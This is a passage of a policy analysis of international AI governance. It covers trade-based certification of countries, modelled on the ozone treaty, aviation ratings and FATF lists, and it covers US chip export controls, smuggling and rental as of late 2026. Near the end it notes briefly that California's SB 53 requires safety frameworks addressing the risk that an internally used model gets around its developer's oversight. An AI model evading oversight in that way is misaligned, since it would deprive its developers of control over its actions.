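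The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, required its members to cut production and use of CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals. It also restricted their trade in these chemicals with non-members. *Article 4* of the treaty, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. Members also had to refuse imports from non-members of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could keep trading if the members found that it met the treaty's limits and it had supplied data to show this.

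South Korea, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, is probably the clearest case of a country that joined under this pressure. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that Korean production covered 36 per cent of the country's use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 52 per cent a year later, so Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. Korea also expected the switch away from these chemicals to cost far more than the aid on offer. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and under the treaty, members might later ban goods made with CFCs.

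Members never carried out that threat. A solvent used to clean a circuit board may leave no detectable trace, and the treaty's experts concluded that testing for traces would cost far more than it was worth. In 1993 the members agreed in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that such a ban was "not feasible" at that stage. Korea may therefore have joined partly because of a threat that members could not have enforced.

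The Montreal Protocol needed financial aid as well as trade restrictions to attract developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990, and India and China made clear they wanted financial assistance first. The members set up a fund to pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals, with $160 million for 1991–93 and another $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. Membership then grew quickly to 163 countries by 1997, and according to the WTO, ratification became universal in 2009. The OECD thinks the effects of the trade rules and the money can't be separated, but it describes how they reinforced each other. Each new member shrank the market left to non-members, so the money that brought in India and China also increased the trade pressure on other countries.

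World production and use of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, had fallen by about 60 per cent by 1993, partly because substitutes were cheaper than industry had predicted. Very few factories seem to have moved to non-member countries to escape the rules.

Some of the compliance existed only on paper. In the 1990s smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of banned chemicals a year, sometimes by labelling new CFCs as recycled ones, which the limits didn't cover. Developing countries were due to stop using CFCs by 2010, but Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite a 2019 study that found a recent rise in CFC-11 emissions from China. Scientists discovered the rise by measuring the air, but they have no equivalent way to detect an unlicensed AI model.

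### Airlines, ships and banks

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for aviation and audits national regulators. It can't keep a country's aircraft out of foreign airports, but its members can. For example, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, rates other countries' regulators on whether they meet ICAO standards. A poor rating for a regulator restricts all of its country's airlines, however careful each one is.

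In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats under their own names on flights that Mexican partners operated. American competitors could still expand as travel recovered from the pandemic. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023.

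The downgrade gave Mexico's airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator, and the government made changes within about two years. But the FAA had already downgraded Mexico in 2010 and restored its rating a few months later. A country can satisfy the assessors and then let its standards slip.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better engines, navigation and training must explain much of that improvement, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect of ratings. ICAO has also helped countries improve. After it audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from four countries went there to train staff.

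Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982, maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports against international safety rules. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious faults, and can ban it after repeated detentions. The authorities also rank the countries where ships are registered by how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships from badly ranked countries face more inspections and can be banned sooner. Delays are expensive, so a bad ranking gives owners a reason to register their ships elsewhere.

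In recent years inspectors have detained roughly 3 to 4 per cent of the ships they checked. That rate doesn't measure how much safer the system has made shipping, because inspectors choose riskier ships to check. Owners can also get around the ranking by registering the same ship in another country without changing much on board. An AI developer might likewise move its legal headquarters to a certified country and leave its data centres where they were, so a certification scheme would have to take into account where training takes place.

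The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up, has 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list", and the worst cases on a "black list". Foreign banks and investors may ask more questions, charge more or go elsewhere when a country is grey-listed, even though grey-listing doesn't require anyone to impose sanctions.

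In a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was on the grey list. The estimate is uncertain because countries with weak financial controls may have other problems that deter investors. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which of these to adjust for, but they may have missed some.

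The FATF has changed what laws say. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The FATF also rates whether the laws work in practice, and countries did much worse on that measure. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so it is hard to tell whether laundering has fallen.

The burden falls more heavily on poor countries, which need many of the same specialists as rich ones to pass an assessment and can less easily afford to lose foreign capital. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on countries with larger financial sectors and put fewer of the poorest countries on the list.

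### Certifying governments

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify how countries oversee civilian, but not military, AI. The IAIO would set minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them. Trager and colleagues call this jurisdictional certification because the certificate goes to a country rather than to a company or a model.

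Under the proposal, a country might have to license the development and release of models trained with more than perhaps $10^{24}$ operations to qualify. It would also license the companies that train large models and the data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Those data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers, so an unlicensed developer would have trouble finding anywhere to train its models. A country that couldn't afford its own inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for it.

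Members would refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold advanced chips from those countries. The WTO's shrimp rulings suggest that the import ban could be lawful if members applied it fairly.

The proposal would reach further than an ordinary condition on sale, because it would also affect models that the example developer never put on the market. If its home country had no certificate, members would block the developer's online service, and the manufacturer of the medical device would have to find another model or lose those markets. To get a certificate, the home country would have to license large training runs, including those for models that the developer meant to use only in its own research.

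### Why members might enforce the rules

International agreements often suffer from free-riding. Each member would like the others to turn away cheap goods from uncertified countries while it keeps buying them. If enough members keep buying, the uncertified countries lose very little.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of its certification scheme. In the basic version, members choose whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its law before it gets a certificate. A member that repealed them would lose its certificate, and the other members would then have to refuse its goods too.

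Countries normally have to work together to punish a rule-breaker, but Trager and colleagues argue that loss of market access would be the default punishment unless countries worked together to avoid it. The argument is convincing for small lapses, because customs officers apply the law as it stands and changing it takes political effort.

It is weaker when a government keeps the law but tells customs officers not to enforce it. The IAIO would then have to notice this and decide to withdraw the country's certificate. If the country had a large economy, other members would have strong reasons to vote against withdrawal, because their own companies would lose sales and suppliers. The strong version therefore moves some of the collective-action problem into the IAIO's governing board. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a related danger that if a few important markets left, others might follow,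 and the scheme could shrink back to the basic version or collapse.

A 2022 study of treaties found that those with trade or finance provisions were more likely to achieve their aims. This supports using the threat of lost market access to make countries regulate AI, though governments may agree to trade penalties mainly where they already intend to cooperate.

### When is it worth staying outside?

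Suppose a country's lax AI rules have led developers to build laboratories and data centres there, which bring in an extra $2 billion a year. Proper oversight would end that income and cost another $500 million a year, so regulating would cost the country $2.5 billion a year. The country also earns $20 billion a year in wages and profits from exports that contain AI or were made with it. These figures are invented.

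Let $m$ be the share of those earnings that comes from sales to IAIO members. Let $r$ be the share of the blocked earnings that the country can't replace by selling to someone else. It gains by regulating if

$$m \times r \times \$20\ \text{billion} > \$2.5\ \text{billion}$$

| | Small group of members | Large group of members |
|---|---|---|
| Share of export earnings from members ($m$) | 10% | 70% |
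| Share of blocked earnings it can't replace ($r$) | 25% | 60% |
| Yearly loss if it stays out | $0.5 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Yearly cost of regulating | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Cheaper choice | Stay out | Regulate |

An excluded country's loss grows faster than the group's membership because other buyers also become harder to find. The OECD saw the same effect in the ozone treaty. A group can therefore work with few members if they buy a lot. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major players could start the regime it proposes.

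If only the small group took part, its members would have to offer this one country more than $2 billion a year to make up the difference. The ozone fund had $240 million for its first three years. Paying countries to regulate AI could be much more expensive than paying them to give up CFCs, especially if they think lax rules will attract a large future industry. The proposal includes low-cost monitoring for poorer countries and calls for the IAIO or another body to share safe AI technology, but it doesn't give a budget.

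The calculation also assumes that the government cares only about money. A country that expects its military position to depend on AI may accept losing $8.4 billion a year rather than regulate. A country that fears an AI accident may regulate without any pressure.

### Finding the AI inside the goods

A customs officer can find out which model is in a household robot, but can't tell by inspecting a chair whether its designer used a model from an uncertified country. The members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar problem with circuit boards made using CFCs, even though CFCs sometimes left traces that an expensive test could find.

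In the example, the large group's threat depends on customs catching the goods. If officers caught only one banned shipment in ten and the rest sold normally, the expected loss would fall from $8.4 billion to $840 million, and the country would stay out. They would need to catch at least

$$\frac{2.5}{8.4} \approx 0.30$$

or about 30 per cent.

Trager and colleagues suggest relying on records, as the Forest Stewardship Council does when it certifies wood from well-managed forests. Nobody can tell where a plank came from by looking at it, so the council has auditors follow the wood from one certified company to the next. Companies could keep similar records for AI, with digital marks that show who owns a file and whether anyone has altered it. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods.

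*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes cryptographic receipts that show which version of a model did a piece of work, together with logs that nobody can alter. Such a receipt could prove that a furniture company used a certified model to design a chair, but it couldn't rule out that the designer had also asked an uncertified model for ideas.

That paper proposes that democracies block uncertified "agentic services", meaning AI services that act for a customer, at their digital borders. This is easier to enforce than a ban on everything made with AI, because the service is itself the product, but it puts less pressure on other governments. If only $3 billion of the invented country's earnings came from AI services, the large group's ban would cost it about $1.3 billion a year. That is less than the cost of regulating, so the ban may not change its government's mind.

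### Copied and published weights

Under the proposal, members would require any AI used in making a product to have been trained in a certified country. It would therefore be illegal for a company in a certified country to download weights published by a developer in an uncertified one, adapt them and sell the result. But after enough adaptation, an inspector might struggle to tell where the weights came from. Thieves could also copy a model from a certified country and run it elsewhere, which takes far less computing power than training it.

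Trager and colleagues accept that a model is difficult to contain once it exists, so they want regulators to act before and during training. The licences they propose would let a regulator control who has access to a model and require protection against theft. These measures should reduce the number of dangerous models that leak from member countries. They would not stop a developer from training and publishing a model in a non-member country that already has enough chips.

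The threat of losing market access also affects only people with something to sell. A government may regulate AI to protect its exporters, but a criminal who uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital has no exports to lose. To prevent such an attack, the scheme would have to get the developer's government to stop the developer from publishing the model.

### A leading AI power that stays out

Mexico needed the American market much more than the United States needed Mexican airlines. If the United States refused to join the IAIO, that imbalance would work against the members. They would have to give up many of the best AI models and a large share of American goods before the United States felt much pressure, and it could respond with tariffs. In recent trade deals, some potential members have also promised not to discriminate against American digital products.

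China would be hard to exclude for similar reasons. Neither country signed the September 2026 call for compulsory testing of the most advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties, including this one, and concluded that its own proposed treaty would be effective only with both countries.

Trager and colleagues try to make it easier for a leading AI power to join the IAIO. The country's own regulator would inspect its companies, so foreign inspectors wouldn't see the companies' secrets. The IAIO's board might reserve seats for the most advanced AI countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for nuclear technology. The IAIO could also be a private non-profit, which countries could set up without a treaty.

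These measures make joining easier but give a leading country little reason to join. Its own companies might push it to do so. Trager and colleagues note that American industry is thought to have supported the Montreal Protocol partly because it wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. American AI companies that already have to meet state laws might want the same, but they might find it easier to lobby for weaker laws at home.

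A country that lost access to IAIO markets might also find new partners elsewhere. In 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), open to a wide range of countries. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes its appeal to countries as that of a body "that asks only that they be sovereign". WAICO emphasises access to AI and economic development, and accepts weaker shared rules in return for more members. In the worked example, finding new partners there would lower $r$, the share of blocked earnings the country can't replace.

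The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) shows how some potential members might see a scheme that withholds chips. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations and argues that export controls and "technological blockades" are making countries less willing to cooperate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led that project, also co-wrote the certification proposal, so supporters of international AI oversight can pursue it through both approaches.

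### Certifying without a safety standard

An organisation can't certify that a country meets a standard until its members agree on one. Scholefield and colleagues found that experts don't yet know how to design AI model tests that are both reliable and complete. For example, slightly rewording a question can change a model's score. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that tests couldn't yet give confident assurance that a system was safe.

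Proposals also disagree about which models to regulate. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds between $10^{21}$ and $10^{25}$ training operations, a 10,000-fold range. Countries that agreed on the principle could still spend years arguing over the threshold.

Trager and colleagues reply that the scheme should start once there is enough agreement on minimum rules, and that it certifies a country's oversight. This is a reasonable answer to part of the objection, because an assessor can check that a country has a law, qualified inspectors and the power to stop a training run even if the assessor can't prove that any model is safe. The FAA also assesses foreign regulators and doesn't test every foreign aircraft. But aviation regulators enforce detailed standards based on decades of accident investigations. An AI regulator could have good staff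 and strong powers and still approve a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger.

Setting better standards may also require secret information. If a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a threshold based on the number of operations becomes too high. The IAIO would need to know about the method, but telling it could help the company's competitors or a rival country. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a stricter standard without explaining why, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. They concede that other members might find such a recommendation less persuasive.

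### Using the certificate as a weapon

A government could use certification to keep out foreign competitors or to punish a rival for unrelated reasons. The assessments would involve judgement, particularly about whether a regulator was competent, so a biased decision could look like a technical one. Governments might also try to learn about each other's technology through inspections. Trager and colleagues say states are believed to have used the IAEA in this way.

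The proposal's main protection against spying is to leave inspections to each country's own regulator. This makes cheating easier, because a government that wants its companies to win has a reason to report that they follow the rules. The IAIO would audit the regulator, but it would see less than an inspector inside the company. Some countries might then run their own assessments, as the FAA does in aviation. According to the proposal, making other countries accept such checks on their companies would be controversial and might make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

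To limit political bias, the IAIO proposal would put technical experts, civil society and countries without advanced AI industries on the board alongside the leading AI powers. The ozone treaty went further by exempting non-members that met its limits from its trade restrictions. If the IAIO likewise assessed any country that asked, member or not, governments would find it harder to use membership as an excuse for shutting out a rival. A country that was shut out could also appeal to the WTO, though it might wait years for a ruling.

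### What later proposals changed

Several later proposals rely on chips more than on traded goods. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses a "club approach", in which countries would get the most advanced chips only if they accepted shared oversight. It warns that this could seriously harm the American chip industry and weaken US technological leadership. If only one country acted, risky projects could also move to places with less scrutiny.

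*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members wouldn't export large quantities of the best AI chips to a country until an international agency had found that the country complied with safeguards. Like the earlier idea, this judges countries, but customs officers would no longer have to detect AI in goods such as chairs.

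Scholefield and colleagues put more weight on examining models directly. Under the treaty they propose, government AI safety institutes would test models above a computing threshold during development, and member states would have to pause any that posed an unacceptable risk. Auditors would also check developers' security and management. This approach deals better with a dangerous model developed in a well-regulated country, but it requires governments to accept much closer scrutiny of their leading companies and depends on the same immature tests.

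*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI. Countries that joined would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against countries that threatened the agreement. The paper says governments may not be ready for such an agreement and suggests starting with transparency and measures to build trust. It also names two threats that an import ban might not stop: countries that remain outside the agreement, and secret state-backed projects in member countries. Secret projects don't need foreign customers, though they do need chips.

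## What can export controls add?

Export controls can act before a model exists, by withholding something the developer needs to build it, whereas import conditions apply only once somebody offers a product. A shortage of American chips would therefore affect even a Chinese developer that has no American customers and can ignore American rules on selling AI.

Export controls are imprecise, though, because the same chip can train a model that reads X-rays or one that finds flaws in power-station software. An official deciding on a licence therefore mostly has to judge the buyer. The controls also don't cover chips that a company buys and uses in its own country, so an American developer can fill a data centre in Texas without an export licence, however dangerous the model it plans to train.

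### How the controls on chips work

The American controls matter most because American companies design most of the best AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 2,000 H200s, powerful chips from the American company Nvidia, for a data centre.

The seller first checks the control list. It covers AI chips mainly by their "total processing performance", which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

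$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

which is high enough to put it on the list. The seller then looks at the destination. Malaysia is one of the countries for which these chips now need a licence.

The seller must also find out who will use the chips, because the buyer might belong to a Chinese group or plan to rent the chips to Chinese customers. The regulations treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller gains nothing by not asking. The Bureau then refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that later starts providing a lot of computing to Chinese companies may also need a licence for that change, even if it had no part in the original sale.

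The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the United States needs a legal basis for controlling it. American law provides two. The controls can cover a foreign product if it contains enough controlled American parts or software. Under the "foreign direct product rule", they can also cover a product made with certain American technology or equipment, even if it contains no American parts. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes new rules of this second kind, which the Bureau added in December 2024 for advanced chips and the machines that make them.

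These rules work because buyers have few alternatives. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. All these companies use American technology and want to keep using it, so they generally follow American rules in their own countries too.

### American policy in December 2026

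The United States introduced its controls on AI chips in October 2022 and then tightened them. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries would have had quotas, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have stayed shut out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

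Two newer rules set out most of the current policy. One, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), made it possible to sell H200 chips to China. Officials previously refused licences for these sales by default. Since January, they have considered applications case by case when the seller meets a list of conditions.

The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and deals with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting had been legal because the Bureau had held since 2009 that a cloud company selling computing power was not exporting, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for the chips if they will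 go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country, but it still doesn't treat the rental itself as an export.

Significant means a total processing performance above 12 million, which in H200s is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{chips}$$

At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H200s would take about a year to do $10^{25}$ operations, the point at which the EU's heavier duties begin, and more than ten years to do $10^{26}$, California's threshold. The limit is therefore well below what a frontier developer needs. A Chinese company could try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several operators. The rule counts linked data centres together, and training one model across unlinked ones is slow and awkward, but the company could still use the chips for smaller experiments.

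| What the seller wants to do | Is an American licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Ship H200s from the US to a company in China | Yes; case by case if the seller meets the January conditions |
| Ship more powerful chips to China | Yes; officials presume refusal |
| Ship H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in another country | Yes; officials presume refusal |
| Ship H200s to a local company in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Yes |
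| Ship H200s to an American company in one of those five countries | No, if the seller meets reporting requirements and there is no significant Chinese use |
| Ship H200s to a French data centre that will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer | Yes; case by case |

The Bureau chose the five countries because it thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. The November rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January, so details may change.

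### Are model weights controlled?

The United States has no general export control on model weights. The 2025 framework would have created one for models trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the framework exempted published weights and any unpublished model less powerful than the best published one. The control would therefore have loosened automatically whenever somebody published a more powerful model. It would also have covered some weights that developers produced abroad on chips made with American technology. The November 2026 rule deleted the entry for weights from the control list.

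The government can still restrict particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's. That order is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's older position, which Wiley also describes, that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it. A developer can't safely assume its model is free of export controls just because the list no longer mentions weights.

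Export controls would be much harder to enforce on model weights than on chips, because a thief can carry a model's weights on a portable drive. Ten thousand chips fill a warehouse and need a power supply that may be visible in satellite images.

### What conditions can a licence carry?

A licence can require more than a promise not to resell. Under the January rule, an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment of H200s. For each chip model, the total computing power sold to China cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen its customers and explain how it will guard the chips. The seller must give the Bureau a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

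One condition also covers models. A Chinese cloud company that rents out the chips needs the Bureau's agreement to pass weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. It must also prevent prohibited military users from accessing any algorithm trained on the chips. An American rule could therefore restrict what a Chinese developer does with its weights, although most American developers face no such rule.

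The withdrawn 2025 framework would have gone further on security. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes licence exceptions for companies that met security requirements, and rules for storing advanced models in riskier countries. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), approved data-centre operators were due to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026. The government had abandoned the framework by then.

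All these conditions are meant to stop chips and models from reaching the wrong people. The laboratory tests whether an H200 is as fast as the seller claims, but nobody has to test whether a model trained on it could help someone make a pathogen. The Bureau could probably add such a test. Its powers rest on national security and foreign policy, which would justify testing for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons more easily than testing for bias. It might also require a data centre to report every training run above $10^{26}$ operations, or to refuse to start one until the developer had shown how it would protect the weights. If the example developer rented that data centre, the condition would apply to its research models as well as to the one it sells.

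Licence conditions would be hard to enforce. Under the January rule, the Bureau relies heavily on what the seller reports, and the seller relies on what the buyer tells it. American officials can't inspect a data centre in China without Beijing's consent. If they discover a breach, they can refuse the next licence, which is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year. But they can't easily take back the chips it already has. Conditions should work better in a country whose government lets inspectors in.

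### Smuggling, renting and stockpiling

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a December 2024 stock of about 100,000 H100s (an earlier Nvidia chip with the same processing speed as the H200), though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

Later estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had been diverted or gone missing. Since smugglers try not to leave evidence, it estimated the true total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

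Customs records also suggest evasion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. Chinese importers have less reason to hide the trade because the law they are evading is mainly American.

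Chinese companies also rent chips. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analyst estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent, though Chinese companies used only part of that supply. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. One Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials began mapping this legal rental trade in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

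Buyers can also stock up before a rule takes effect. The 2025 framework gave most companies four months to comply, long enough to place large orders. The Bureau's November 2026 rule took effect only three days after its release.

The largest known stock is now held up by Beijing rather than Washington. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That is nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. The number needs some caution because Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China in the quarter that ended in October were $2.4 billion, equal to only 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Most of the stock must therefore have come from other sales.

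### From fewer chips to a later model

The controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States, yet the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. Part of the explanation is that developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, and the leader has $k$ times as much as its rival. If nothing else differs, the rival arrives later by

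$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

If $g$ is 3, a rival with half the leader's computing power is between seven and eight months behind, and one with a tenth is about two years behind. So a large shortage of chips can produce a fairly short delay. If Grunewald is right, China would lose nearly half its computing power if the United States ended both smuggling and renting. With $g$ still at 3, that loss would put China about another seven months behind.

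The formula leaves out that Chinese developers can narrow the gap without more chips by reading published research and learning from American models' answers. It also leaves out that they can put most of their chips into a few models. A shortage then harms those models less than it harms a company's ability to run experiments and serve customers.

### Do controls speed up China's independence?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that export controls give the Chinese market to local competitors. In April 2026 he called conceding it "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, if Chinese developers keep buying Nvidia chips, they will keep writing software for them, and Chinese chipmakers will struggle to find customers. The Commerce Department made a similar argument in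 January, when Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Opponents of the sales want to keep computing power away from Chinese developers while the United States is ahead. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* compares the sales with what Huawei, China's main chipmaker, could supply. Huawei's best chip had about 60 per cent of the H100's performance, and the company didn't plan to release one close to the H200 until late 2027. The January rule's cap would have allowed sales equal to about 900,000 H200s, more than twice the average estimate of 390,000 for Huawei's 2026 output.

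Later events count against Huang's argument. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted the imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans for more. If China limits its purchases even when it may buy, selling to it won't do much to keep it dependent. In 2015, seven years before the controls, Beijing had also set targets for making more of its own chips. The controls may still have made it pursue those targets harder, but nobody can observe what it would have done without the controls.

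The dispute is clearer if chips and chipmaking machines are considered separately. A ban on selling chips gives Huawei a protected market, which probably helps it, but a ban on selling the machines makes that market harder for Huawei to fill. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names the machines as one of China's two main bottlenecks, along with unstable, badly documented software for Chinese chips. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Software tends to improve once many people have to use it, so the software bottleneck may not last as long as the one in machines.

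### Why voluntary coordination falls short

The machines come largely from the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States needs other governments' help or at least their acceptance. The obvious forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Its members exchange information about exports and agree on lists of goods to control, but each country decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

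The main weakness, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), is that members can change the lists only by consensus. Russia is a member, and others have accused it of blocking updates. Outdated lists are a particular problem for chips, because a performance limit that covers only the best products one year may cover ordinary ones a few years later, and new kinds of equipment may not be listed at all.

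Governments have worked around this by acting in smaller groups. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, after talks with Washington. This was possible because only a few countries make the machines, so far fewer than 42 governments had to agree.

The United States has also relied on pressure, warning in the November rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to advanced chips. Such threats have drawbacks, and complaints from allies were one reason the Trump administration dropped the 2025 framework. They also work only while other countries need what the United States controls. Model weights don't give it that leverage, because any country with enough chips can produce them. The strongest open-weight models already come from China, which isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

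## Which rules apply before an AI model is sold?

A developer can train a model on chips in its own country, keep the weights on its own servers and use the model for years without offering it to anyone. Import conditions never apply to such a model. Most sector rules don't either, because they apply only once a company sells a product or uses it on patients, passengers or borrowers.

A few sector rules apply before a product is sold, when research could hurt people outside the company. California requires a permit to test a driverless car on public roads, and the FDA can stop a drug trial before it begins. AI developers test their models on their own computers, where no sector regulator has a comparable role. Yet an AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, may be able to reach the internet from those computers.

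### The example developer's research model

Suppose the example developer works in California and earned $2 billion last year. It trains a second model, stronger than the one it sells, with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Its researchers use this model to write code and run experiments, and customers never get access to it.

| Rule | Trigger | Does it reach the research model? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | An offer to customers in the country | No |
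| Medical-device rules | Sale of a device, or tests on patients | No |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | A training run above $10^{26}$ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, plus a link to New York | No, if the model stays in California |
| Export controls | Sending chips or know-how abroad, or giving foreigners access | Only in part |
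| Computer-crime and negligence law | Unauthorised access, or harm | Only after something goes wrong |

Export controls don't cover chips that a developer installs in its own country, but an order like the one Anthropic received in June could stop some of the developer's own researchers from using the research model. A government could go further and require developers to report large domestic training runs. The Biden administration did this under its 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

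SB 53 applies most directly to the research model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run above the threshold, so the law applies before the model is finished. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews those risks when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

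California's Office of Emergency Services receives the company's regular summaries of these risks but can't bar the company from using the model. The company must publish a report on a model only when it releases that model to others, so the public might never learn that the research model exists.

The revenue test creates another gap, because it makes some duties depend on sales even though the law covers internal use. A laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing could train the same model without having to write a framework or send summaries, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

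### Employees and courts

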